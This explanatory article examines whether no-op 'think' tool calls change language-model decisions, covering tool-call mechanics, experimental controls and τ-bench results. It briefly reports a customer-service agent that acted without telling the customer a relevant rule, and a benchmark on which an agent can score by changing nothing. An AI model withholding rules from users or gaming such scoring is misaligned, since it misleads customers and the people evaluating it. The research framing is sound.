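# Do no-op tool-call formats change how language models reach decisions?

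## What is a no-op tool call, and what does the model do when it makes one?

When a language model makes a no-op tool call, it writes a function call, but no outside program does any work in response. The name comes from programming, where a "no-op" (short for "no operation") is an instruction that has no effect. A no-op tool returns nothing, or at most a fixed acknowledgement, whereas most tools do something such as search the web, query a database or run code, and return something the model did not have before.

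The best-known example is the "think" tool, which takes a thought as its only input and does nothing except store it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recommended the tool to developers in March 2025. It took the definition from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer-service agent, and reported better scores there when Claude had the tool. Since the tool only stores the thought, either writing the thought as a function call changes what the model decides next, or the improvement comes from something that would work just as well in ordinary text, such as more room to reason or better instructions. Telling these explanations apart requires some idea of what a model does when it calls a tool.

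### Tokens, training and tools

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software then draws one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. The sequence is called the model's context, and the context window is its maximum length.

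The probabilities depend on the context and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed while people use the model. Training usually begins with "pre-training" on a huge body of text, which produces a base model (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations or well-formed tool calls. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the token choices in the high-scoring attempts more probable.

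Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It can help because every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can build on intermediate results. Many recent models have a built-in version, extended thinking, which puts the reasoning in a block separate from the reply.

A model cannot run a tool itself. It writes a request, and the developer's software must carry it out and add the result to the conversation (Hugging Face, *Tool use*). In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, the security researcher Can Bölük (2026) would delete the phrase "the model decided to call a tool" because user turns, system prompts and calls are all just delimiters in one stream of tokens. He is right about the mechanism, but "decision" is still a useful word for the outcome, meaning the action the software carries out or the answer the user gets.

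### One think call, step by step

The developer starts by describing the tool in a schema, a short structured text in a notation called JSON. Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, reprinted Anthropic's version. With the description shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "think",
  "description": "Write down a thought. Nothing new comes back and no data changes.",
  "input_schema": {
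    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"thought": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["thought"]
  }
}
```

The software that serves the model turns this schema into prompt text. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* opens with a line announcing a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI's Harmony format lists the tools as type declarations in a message above the user's first question. The code behind a tool never enters the prompt. Hugging Face's parser, for example, reads only the function's name, its arguments and the comment that describes it. So `think` appears in the prompt as the same kind of entry as a tool that issues refunds.

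Suppose a customer wants to drop one item from an order that has not shipped, and the shop's rules allow only the cancellation of whole orders. The model has already looked up the order. If a tool call is the continuation that comes up, the model writes a marker that opens the call, then the name and the argument:

```json
{"name": "think", "arguments": {"thought": "The order is still pending, so I can only cancel all of it. The customer wants to drop one item. I should ask before I cancel anything."}}
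```

The markers vary between model families. NVIDIA lists parsers, the programs that pick calls out of a model's output, for formats including XML-style tags, JSON behind a special marker, and a grammar specific to Google's Gemma 4. Inside the argument, the model still writes ordinary prose one token at a time, as it would in a chain of thought. By the time the closing marker appears, the model has finished any reasoning in the call, and no software has acted on it yet.

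Generation stops at the closing marker. The software would then fetch the weather if the model had called a weather tool, but `think` gives it nothing to run, so it supplies a stock result. In the coding agent documented in *ThinkTool (Think)*, the result is always the sentence "Your thought has been logged." The same code records the thought's length for usage statistics and displays the thought on screen, but these side effects add nothing to the model's context. The software adds the result to the context and starts the model again. The model continues from a sequence that now contains the thought, and perhaps writes a question to the customer.

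The plain-text version of this step is the thought alone, at the start of the reply:

> The order is still pending, so I can only cancel all of it. The customer wants to drop one item. I should ask before I cancel anything.

There is no schema, no marker, no result and no pause.

### What can differ when the weights do not

In plain text, the model draws a thought *t* from P(*t* | *c*), where *c* is the conversation so far, and then draws a decision *d* from P(*d* | *c*, *t*). With the think tool, the context also holds the tool list *L*, the opening marker and tool name *w*, and the closing marker and result *r*. The model therefore draws the thought from P(*t* | *L*, *c*, *w*) and the decision from P(*d* | *L*, *c*, *w*, *t*, *r*). The function P is the same in both cases because the weights are the same, but its inputs differ. The format could therefore lead the model to write a different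 thought, or to write the same thought and act on it differently, or it could make no difference. The result *r* cannot add a fact about the order, since it is the same sentence whatever the thought was.

Adding a few tokens to a model's reply can change its behaviour considerably, at least in a case related to no-op tool calls. Reasoning models normally open a reply with a long block of thinking. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers pre-filled that block with a single line saying the thinking was finished. With the same weights, the models used far fewer tokens and, given several attempts per problem, solved about as many as before. The method is not reliable, because other researchers found that models sometimes started reasoning again, in some cases without any marker to show it. *Thinking Inertia*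 (2026) likewise treats a missing thinking block as only a surface sign, which does not establish what the response contains. A plain-text control has the same weakness, because a model without the think tool can still reason elsewhere in its reply.

The tool list can also include advice on how to reason. In the coding agent's version, the description lists five occasions for using the tool, and one entry recommends brainstorming several fixes for a bug and assessing which is simplest. This advice might help in any format, so comparing agents with and without the tool tests the call format and the instructions together.

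Training also attaches habits to tool-call tokens. In Willison's explanation of the think tool, the model has already learned when to call a tool, and the think tool uses that learning to cue it to stop and write down more thoughts. On this account, tool-call tokens tended to appear in training where something was missing, and tool results tended to come before a considered next step. The idea is plausible, but Willison offers no test of it.

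Bölük gives a small demonstration that the form of a call matters even when the model's weights stay the same. He gave models a keypad puzzle through five different interfaces, one of which had no tool list and asked for replies in emoji. A weaker model, Luna, escaped in only seven games out of ten when the interface packed two numbers into one, and the emoji interface came out best. The stronger Claude Opus matched the emoji result with ordinary tool calls but used two to three times as many tokens. Bölük attributes this to reinforcement learning, which he says makes a model reliable on the call formats it practised, and those are flat and simple. If so, the think tool, which takes a single string, has a familiar form. But he ran only ten games per interface, and his tools returned real clues, unlike a no-op. The demonstration tests how well models operate an interface and gives little evidence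 about how they reason.

A think call also splits one reply into two runs of the model, which can affect its built-in thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request after a user's message typically involves most of the reasoning, while later requests that only process tool results can skip thinking even at the highest effort settings. The run that begins after "Your thought has been logged" is one of those later requests. When a researcher forces the call on Claude models that allow it, the response starts with the call and has no thinking block, so forcing `think` adds one kind of reasoning but removes another. Several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject forced calls.

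The model may also be able to work from the think tool's text for longer than from its built-in reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the service strips thinking blocks from earlier turns on older Claude models and keeps them on most newer ones. vLLM, a program for running open models, has code that drops old reasoning messages from conversations in the Harmony format and keeps the other messages. Neither process removes a thought written inside a tool call, because it is outside the reasoning channel.

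The last difference is that plain text in a reply goes to the user. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) defines the think tool as one that neither queries nor changes the environment and that adds a trace which the agent can see in later steps but the user cannot. The paper describes a retail case close to the example above, with GPT-4o as the agent. Without the tool, the agent told the customer that it could cancel only the entire order, and the customer kept the order. When the researchers enforced a private thought before each step, the agent never mentioned the rule, and the customer confirmed the cancellation. One pair of conversations cannot establish that the tool caused the lapse, and the private thought did not mention the rule either. But the case does show how the format could matter even if the quality of the reasoning stayed the same. A user who reads the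 reasoning may answer differently, and the answer becomes part of the context.

The software's developer decides whether the user sees the thought. The coding agent, for example, shows it. Developers get at most a summary of Claude's built-in thinking, but tool inputs are never summarized, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. A think call therefore leaves a verbatim record. That record has become harder to get on current Claude models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a reasoning field in a tool input among the common triggers for a refusal, and the company now recommends extended thinking over a think tool in most cases. Anthropic originally argued that extended thinking happened before the response began, while the tool let Claude stop and think partway through, after new information had arrived. Newer Claude models also think between tool calls, which removes much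 of that difference.

### Four kinds of call that are easy to confuse

In all four arrangements below, the tool call gives the model little or no outside information for its next step. The arrangements differ in what the call returns and in what the developer has disclosed.

| Kind of call | What comes back | Does the prompt disclose that nothing runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Pure no-op | Nothing, or a fixed acknowledgement | Yes, in the usual think-tool descriptions |
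| Self-call tool | Text from a second run of the same model | No such notice would be true: the model runs again |
| Real tool, result withheld | A blank or an error where data should be | No, the schema promises data |
| Simulated tool taken for real | Canned or invented data | No |

Developers generally disclose in the tool description that a pure no-op does nothing. Anthropic writes that its think tool will not obtain new information or change the database. The coding agent's description adds that no code runs, and the think tool in *rig-core 0.35.0*, an open-source library, reuses Anthropic's wording. Any effect a think call has on a decision therefore does not depend on tricking the model into expecting data.

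Some tools are borderline cases. Docker documents a scratchpad that returns every stored thought on each call, so the result contains no new facts but repeats a growing amount of old text. Anthropic suggests a `send_to_user` tool that returns only a simple acknowledgement, as a think tool might, but it also shows the user a message, which is an effect outside the model's context.

A self-call can add ideas that the original call did not contain, because the second run has its own prompt and samples its own tokens. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent has a thinking mode with a separate, tool-free prompt. The model receives the full conversation history and instructions to reinterpret the request and plan the next step in under 100 words. The model still produces the output itself, but the different instructions might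 explain any improvement.

When a tool's result is withheld, the context before the first call is identical to that of a normal run, so withholding the result cannot influence the text of that call. It can only affect what the model does next, when the context lacks the data that the schema specified.

Hugging Face's guide includes an example of a simulated tool. Its temperature function always returns 22, and a comment in the code notes that a real function should check the temperature. The model sees only the function's name, arguments and description, none of which shows that the value is fixed. Asked about Paris, it calls the function, gets 22 and reports that the temperature there is 22°C. The function measures nothing, just as no program does any work for a think call, but here the model uses the returned constant as evidence in its answer.

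## What would show that the format changed the decision and not just the wording?

A think call changes the model's context, so the text that follows will probably differ at least slightly. It is harder to tell whether the model also acts differently, such as by cancelling an order instead of asking the customer first. A different action could have several causes, most of which have little to do with the call format itself.

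### Four explanations and what they predict

The format may change only the wording. In that case, the model would have cancelled the order anyway, and the think call just gives it another place to write down why. This is plausible because a lot of text can change while the outcome stays the same. When Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, restarted an unchanged four-billion-parameter model on 3,380 test questions, 24.56% of its replies differed in their text, but only 1.38% went from right to wrong or back. If a think call changes only the wording, decisions made with it should differ from plain-text decisions no more often than decisions differ between two plain-text runs.

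A think call might instead help by adding tokens, which give the model more computation before it decides. If so, a call filled with dots should work about as well as an equally long call filled with reasoning, and any advantage over plain text should disappear when the plain text is the same length.

The format might instead draw out different reasoning. An empty field labelled "thought" might lead the model to check the shop's rules when it would otherwise have started drafting a reply. The reasoning would then be what changes the decision, and it should have the same effect when written in plain text.

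Finally, the format might trigger a trained habit, so that the model decides differently after a call even when the reasoning is the same word for word. Models have habits about making calls. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes coding requests in which changing the verb "write" to "discuss" could switch a model from calling a tool to answering in text, with the task and the tool list unchanged. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss tries to call tools it knows from training even when the prompt lists none. But the trained-habit explanation requires a habit of deciding differently after a call, not just a habit of making calls. It predicts that moving the same reasoning out of the call will change some decisions.

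All four could be partly true, and the mix could vary between models.

### The conditions that would tell them apart

An experiment could run the same cases through six conditions:

- The model answers directly, without reasoning.
- The model reasons in plain text and then answers.
- The model gets the same request to reason, but writes the reasoning as a no-op call.
- The model's context contains the call, but with a meaningless argument such as a row of dots.
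- The prompt lists the tool, but the model never uses it.
- The researcher copies the reasoning from the no-op call word for word into plain text, and the model continues from there.

Three comparisons between these conditions provide most of the evidence on whether the format changed the decision. In the table, "same" means that decisions differ no more than they do between two runs of one condition.

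| Comparison | Only wording changes | More computation | Different content | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op call and plain-text reasoning | Same | Different if one is longer | Different | Different |
| Meaningless call and direct answer | Same | Different | Same | Possibly different |
| No-op call and its reasoning copied into plain text | Same | Same if the lengths match | Same | Different |

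Listing a tool in the prompt can change a model's answers even if the model rarely calls it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, with no tool and then with a tool on a related topic that could not supply the answer. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. For example, it could identify an anemometer without the tool, but with a weather tool in the prompt it replied that it could only provide weather information. Adding a short instruction that tools did not limit the model's general knowledge raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

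A think tool has no topic, so a model should be less likely to mistake it for a restriction, and two of the six models barely changed even with the topical tools. Still, if decisions change when a researcher adds a think tool to the prompt, the researcher can't attribute the change to the call without also testing the tool list alone.

The meaningless argument serves as a placebo. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, show why a placebo is useful, although they tested added prompt text, not tool calls. They trained a tiny model, with 125 million parameters, on about 92 million words of French for BabyLM, a challenge to build language models from limited text. Putting French–English dictionary entries before English test questions appeared to raise scores on three tasks by 5 to 9 points, but part of the rise came from an answer template they changed at the same time.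 With the template held constant, relevant entries raised scores by 2.33 points on average, random, irrelevant entries by 2.60, and entries that paired an English word with itself by 1.60.

So the translations in the entries explained none of the gain. The results are uncertain, because scores on one of the three tasks did not change in any condition, and retraining the model on the same text in a different order shifted its score on a related test by 4.9 points. But without the placebo, the dictionary would have seemed to work.

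A placebo can also disrupt the model, which makes its effect harder to interpret. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports tests on models that decide whether to intervene. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, which suggests that the filler itself was disruptive. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards those made with the full reasoning, so the content had some influence, though a modest one. A row of dots in a think call could likewise change decisions just because it is unusual there.

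The obvious experiment is to compare a no-op call with plain-text reasoning, and it can produce large gaps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60.6% of a set of competition maths problems with plain-text reasoning and between 84.8% and 93.9% with a no-op reasoning tool. However, the model was free to write different reasoning each time. A gap that large is hard to explain by a change of wording alone, but it does not distinguish between the other three explanations.

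Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, come closest to running the whole list. They gave models school maths problems padded with distracting sentences. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy went as follows:

| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 90.72% |
| Function-calling style, no tools | 86.76% |
| Calculator call that returns a no-op stub | 48.84% |
| Working calculator | 76.60% |

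They attribute the fall of almost 38 points between the second and third rows to the tool-calling protocol. The call format may have caused some of it, but that explanation is hard to accept in full because the instructions and the reasoning changed too. In the tool conditions, they told the model to send all arithmetic to the calculator and "do NOT compute in your head", so when the calculator didn't work, the model had no permitted way to do the sums. They also asked for the final answer before a brief explanation, whereas in the plain-reasoning condition they had the model work through the calculation first. On HotpotQA, whose questions depend more on finding facts, moving from function-calling style to the stub lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by less than one point, though the much smaller Qwen3-4B still lost 14.

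Researchers can also keep a tool call but remove its result, as *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) does with images. This tests the effect of the result but not of the format, which stays in place.

### Holding the reasoning fixed

In five of the six conditions, the model writes its own reasoning, has none, or has nonsense in its place, so changing the format can also change the content. Asking for the same reasoning in both formats does not solve this, because the model samples its reasoning again each time, and one different token early on can change the rest. Of the six conditions, only copying puts the same reasoning in both formats.

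A little algebra shows what the copy adds. Write D(*f*, *t*) for the probability that the model cancels the order, given format *f* and thought *t*. The difference between a think call and ordinary plain-text reasoning is then

D(call, *t*₁) − D(plain, *t*₂) = [D(call, *t*₁) − D(plain, *t*₁)] + [D(plain, *t*₁) − D(plain, *t*₂)],

where *t*₁ is the thought from the call and *t*₂ is the one the model wrote in plain text. The left bracket compares two formats with the same thought, which is what the trained-habit explanation is about. The right bracket compares two thoughts in the same format. Both contain D(plain, *t*₁), and only the copied condition measures it.

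When copying a thought from a call into plain text, the researcher should keep the tool list in the prompt in both versions, or its effect will be included in the left bracket. The plain-text version also lacks the call's markers, tool name and stock result, so the researcher should add neutral tokens to make up the difference in length. It also makes sense to copy thoughts from plain text into a call, because a format might affect some thoughts more than others.

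No published study appears to have done this with a no-op call, but *Thought Branches* (2025) used the basic technique. The study took portions of the reasoning a model wrote for a question with a misleading hint, moved them into a prompt without the hint, and sampled the answer 100 times. It changed the question around the reasoning rather than the format.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares identical text in a user's message and in the return of a tool call, but the text is a cue about which answer somebody prefers, and the model did not write it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) makes a similar comparison between a user's document and a tool response, with the added problem that the text's position in the conversation also changes.

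The result of such a comparison can depend heavily on how the plain text is presented. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted an unsupported claim about an item's colour code and counted how often Claude Opus 5 adopted it. The model did so in 14 of 24 trials when the claim was in a tool result, and in none of 22 when it was in an earlier assistant message. Bronder then announced both records in advance and put the plain text in the same turn as the tool result. This time the model adopted the claim in 60 of 60 trials from plain text and 57 of 60 from the tool result. Rates this close to 100% could hide a small difference between the formats, but they show that the tool result was not necessary. The first comparison alone would have suggested that tool results carry special authority, and a think-tool study with a weak plain-text version could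 mislead in the same way.

### Counting flips

Suppose a researcher did run the copied condition. Comparing accuracy would still not be enough. Take an invented example, in which an agent handles 100 refund requests and must either approve or refuse each one. It gets 70 right in each format:

| | Plain text right | Plain text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Think call right | 58 | 12 |
| Think call wrong | 12 | 18 |

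Accuracy stays the same when the format changes, but 24 of the 100 decisions flip, 12 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. When the researcher reruns the plain-text version with nothing changed, 20 decisions flip, so the model's ordinary variation is enough to explain most of the 24. The difference of four could easily be chance with only 100 cases. If the two counts are treated as independent, it would take roughly 800 cases to distinguish a gap of four percentage points from chance.

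The excess measures how far the format shifts the agent's decision probabilities. Suppose the agent approves a particular refund with probability *p* in one format and *q* in the other. Two independent runs in different formats disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same format disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), depending on the format. Subtracting the average of those two from the disagreement between formats leaves (*p* − *q*)². If 20 decisions flip on a rerun in either format, an excess of four points corresponds to an average squared shift of 0.04, as if the format had moved every probability by 0.2. So a small excess can come from a fairly large effect. Both formats need reruns because a baseline from the steadier format alone would make the excess look too big.

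Real models produce the same pattern. Rane compressed the stored intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes, and accuracy changed by only 0.13 points. But 3.36% of graded outcomes flipped, and against one reference run 63 became right while 61 became wrong. Restarting the unchanged model flipped 1.38%, and reordering the questions flipped 1.72%, so the compression had a real effect that the change in accuracy didn't show. The model always picked the most probable token, but outcomes could still vary between runs because rounding errors depend on which requests the server processes together, and a tiny difference can change a token. Pairs of restarts differed on anywhere from 25 to 62 questions, so one rerun is not enough to measure this variation, and Rane recommends at least three. His count covers only moves between right and wrong, so a study of decisions should also count switches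 from one wrong action to another.

Other baselines are higher. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) flipped between two runs. When Bronder repeated the tool-result condition four days later, the model adopted the false claim in 7 of 24 trials, down from 14. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed a closed model's answer about as often as asking again in the same order, so the baseline accounted for the entire effect.

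Without reruns, even a large number of changed answers is ambiguous. When Paturi and colleagues added an earlier tool call to the conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 86 correct answers and gained 74, a net fall of 2.4 points. They ran each question once per condition, so we can't tell how many of those 160 changes would have happened anyway.

Rerunning the same prompts cannot show whether an effect depends on their particular phrasing. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) compared a model that gave its decision as a single token with one that wrote it as JSON. With reasoning switched off, the single-token version caught 62.9% of the cases that required a tool call and the JSON version caught 50.6%, a difference of about 12 points. When the researchers presented the same scenarios in a different form, the difference shrank to 2.6 points, and its margin of error included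 zero.

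## Does giving an agent a think tool improve its decisions?

A think tool sometimes improves an agent's decisions, but the effect varies with the model, the task and the instructions that come with the tool. In Anthropic's tests, Claude did much better as an airline agent when it had a think tool and detailed advice on how to reason. When other researchers made five non-Anthropic models write a thought before every step, scores fell more often than they rose. Both groups relied mainly on τ-bench, so their results depend largely on what that benchmark counts as a good decision.

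### How τ-bench scores a decision

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) puts a language model in the role of a customer-service agent for an online shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change a database. A second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she wants whichever saves more money, and to know both amounts.

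Each script has only one correct outcome under the policy. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer asked for. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Mei's agent passes if its only change to the database is a return of the bottle, refunded to the right credit card, and it has told her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

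This scoring suits the question because it depends little on wording, so a think call that only changes how the agent phrases its replies should not change the score. But the scoring can miss some misconduct, such as making the correct return without first asking Mei to confirm it.

Agents often succeed at a task once and then fail it on the next attempt, so Yao and colleagues also defined pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and succeeds in *c* of them, the estimate is

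pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With two successes in three attempts, the task contributes 2/3 to pass^1 and 1/3 to pass^2, because only one of the three possible pairs contains two successes. Pass^1 is simply the average success rate. GPT-4o, the best model they tested, had a pass^1 of 61.2% on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

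The airline part has only 50 tasks, and an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of them, according to Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. In those tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. In retail, doing nothing passes only 5 of the 115 tasks, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026). An airline score can therefore rise because the agent makes fewer changes, even if it understands the rules no better.

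### From no benefit to a large one

Yao and colleagues tried a think function in 2024, and it did not raise scores. They suggested that developers had not trained most function-calling models to reason that way. They mention the result in one sentence without figures, so the effect could have been slightly positive or negative.

Written thoughts did help Yao and colleagues' agents when the agents wrote their actions as ordinary text. They compared ReAct, in which the model writes a thought and then an action, with a version that writes only the action, and the thoughts consistently helped in retail. The text agents had more room to improve, so this doesn't show that the function format cancelled the benefit of thinking. With the strongest models, native function calling beat both text versions, and Yao and colleagues think the thoughts helped partly by making an unfamiliar action format easier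 to use.

The benchmark's software also treats the two kinds of agent differently. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the tool-calling version ends the whole task if the model writes malformed JSON, while the ReAct version lets the task continue. The tool-calling version also runs only the first of several parallel calls. If an agent wrote a think call followed by a refund call in the same turn, the software would log the thought and skip the refund.

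Anthropic got a much better result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. In the airline tasks, pass^1 rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when Claude had both the think tool and an "optimized prompt", which gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. That is a gain of about ten tasks out of fifty. The tool without the special prompt gave a smaller improvement. Arranged by tool and prompt, the airline results look like this:

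| | Standard prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 0.370 | Not tested |
| Think tool | Between 0.370 and 0.570 | 0.570 |

The lack of a test of the optimised prompt on its own is a serious gap. Anthropic advises that such prompts show the model how to break down complex instructions, follow decision trees and check that it has all the information it needs. An agent could do this in plain text, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain needed a think call.

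Anthropic also reported that the think tool with the optimised prompt clearly beat extended thinking, but extended thinking did not get that prompt. With the standard prompt, the two performed about equally well, which suggests that Claude 3.7 benefited from a chance to reason and did not particularly need a tool call to do it.

The airline baseline of 0.370 is also slightly lower than the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing. Claude was solving some tasks that required changes to the database, so it must have been failing some that required leaving it unchanged. Part of the gain could therefore come from refusing more forbidden requests. That would be an improvement in its decisions, but a narrower one than readers might infer from the headline figure, and the size of that part can't be determined from final scores alone.

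In retail, the think tool raised pass^1 from 0.783 to 0.812 without a special prompt, or about three more tasks out of 115. Anthropic attributes the contrast with airline to retail's simpler policy. An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they removed the policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its score fell by 4.4 points in retail and 22.4 in airline. Common sense is enough for many retail tasks, so careful rule-checking has less to improve. The think tool's gains also lasted up to pass^5, so they weren't just luck on single attempts.

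Anthropic made its cleanest comparison on SWE-bench, where a model has to fix real problems in software projects. Across 30 samples with a similar think tool and 144 without, it found an average improvement of 1.6% with the tool. The difference was about one and a half times the standard deviation between samples, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But as in any comparison of agents with and without the tool, the gain could have come from the tool's description or the extra reasoning instead of the call format.

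The company soon relied less on the tool. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025), its SWE-bench set-up no longer included the "planning tool" that Claude 3.7 had used, which was apparently the think tool. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% without it, while Claude 3.7 had scored 62.3% with it. Because the newer model was better in many other ways, the comparison is weak evidence of what the tool would have added, but a high score was clearly possible without it.

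For τ-bench, Anthropic used extended thinking and also encouraged Claude, through a prompt, to write down its thoughts as it worked, separately from its usual thinking mode. It raised the maximum number of steps from 30 to 100 to make room for the additional thinking, although most runs finished in fewer than 30. Anthropic later recommended extended thinking over the think tool, citing "better integration and performance".

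### What happens when every step needs a thought

Li and colleagues took the choice away from the model. They compared agents without a think tool with agents that had to use one before every step. Besides the two τ-bench domains, they used phone tasks from ToolSandbox, another benchmark with simulated users. They ran each condition three times and got these success rates, in per cent, without the tool and then with forced thinking:

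| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.06 → 59.71 | 43.33 → 35.33 | 39.29 → 41.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.33 → 65.51 | 44.00 → 52.00 | 46.73 → 45.24 |
| GPT-5 | 74.78 → 69.57 | 50.67 → 42.00 | 24.85 → 28.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.01 → 63.48 | 50.00 → 49.33 | 41.52 → 41.82 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.77 → 66.67 | 45.33 → 40.67 | 38.10 → 37.05 |

Scores fell in ten of the fifteen comparisons, and the average change across all fifteen was a drop of about two points. The individual results are noisy. If the 150 airline attempts (three runs of 50 tasks) are treated as independent, GPT-4.1's 8-point gain on them is only about 1.4 standard errors, while its 7.82-point loss in retail is about 2.2. The retail pattern is more convincing than any single result, since four of the five models lost more than four points. GPT-4.1 also became less consistent in retail, where its pass^2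 fell from 63.48% to 52.46%.

GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, so they already reasoned in the baseline without the tool, and the forced thoughts were added to that reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* measures how often the text before an answer is empty and how often it contains explicit inference. A think-tool study could apply the same measures to its baseline.

Forced calls can also use up an agent's limited steps. τ-bench originally allowed 30 actions per task and counted every tool call as an action. Under that limit, a think call before each real action would leave room for only 15 real actions.

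These results do not directly contradict Anthropic's, partly because Li and colleagues tested no Claude model and partly because Anthropic let Claude decide when to think. When the tool is optional, the score averages over conversations with and without a think call. Suppose the tool raises the success rate from 50% to 65% when the model uses it, but the model uses it in only one conversation out of five. The overall gain would be just three points. A researcher could not measure the 15-point effect by comparing conversations with and without a think call, because the model might use the tool mostly in difficult cases, which would make the tool seem to cause failures.

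Forcing the call solves that problem by removing the model's choice, but it also makes the model write thoughts where it otherwise wouldn't, such as before a simple lookup or a goodbye. Those extra thoughts could make an agent's decisions worse, even if the few it would have chosen to write make them better. Testing forced and optional use on the same models would show how much the timing matters.

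The wording of the tool's description also had some effect. Li and colleagues wrote one version that told the agent to reason about the database and its next action, and another that told it to consider what the user needed to know. For GPT-4o, the user-focused version raised the combined retail and airline score from 52.32% to 55.56%. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with the action-focused version, which raised its score from 59.19% to 61.62%. Both models still scored higher without the tool, at 57.78% for GPT-4o and 64.65% for DeepSeek-V3.1. This remained true for GPT-4o when a stronger model, GPT-5, simulated the customer.

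### Thinking can hurt without a think tool

The losses might come from thinking before every action and have little to do with the tool-call format. Experiments on agents that write their thoughts as ordinary text have had similarly mixed results.

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, tested four models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and questions that required looking up several facts. When they removed the models' written thoughts, accuracy rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and fell in five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 10.91 points on the household tasks but gained 16.36 in shopping. Each task had only 55 items, so one item was worth 1.8 points and several of the differences amount to one or two items. Two of the models, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could still reason internally.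 Claude 3.7 did better without the written thoughts on all three tasks, perhaps because they duplicated reasoning it had already done internally.

More built-in reasoning has not reliably helped on the airline tasks either. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4 scored 44.0% both at its default setting and with high reasoning effort. o4-mini scored 22% with low effort and 18% with high, a difference of only two tasks out of 50. The Claude comparison may be weak evidence because the two runs cost almost the same, $150.15 and $150.29, so the higher setting may barely have changed how much the model wrote.

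The type of action also seems to matter. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 thought before each action in a simulated environment. They improved at perception and planning, but their success rates fell significantly on tasks that needed precise movements, such as alignment and navigation.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples of how a thought can lead to a worse decision. One agent tried to solve a computational problem in its head and never called the code tool, which it used successfully when run without thinking. Another settled on a guess and searched for evidence to confirm it, when a neutral query would have found the answer. A third concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. The researchers chose these cases to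 illustrate failures, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. But in all three, the content of the thought is enough to explain the bad decision, and the same words could have had the same effect in a think call.

Showing that the call format caused the losses in customer service would require comparing think calls with plain-text thoughts on the same tasks. Li and colleagues made a fairly close comparison. They prompted agents without the think tool to reason about the state of the conversation and plan their next action before replying, a method called ProCoT. On retail and airline combined, GPT-4o scored 60.00% with ProCoT and 52.32% with forced think calls, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 64.44% and 59.19%. Both models did better when they reasoned outside the tool, but the ProCoT prompt also contained different instructions about what to reason about, which could account for the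 difference.

### Did the customer need to hear the thoughts?

Another explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that the customer never sees the thought and so may miss an important rule or fact, as in the cancellation case described earlier.

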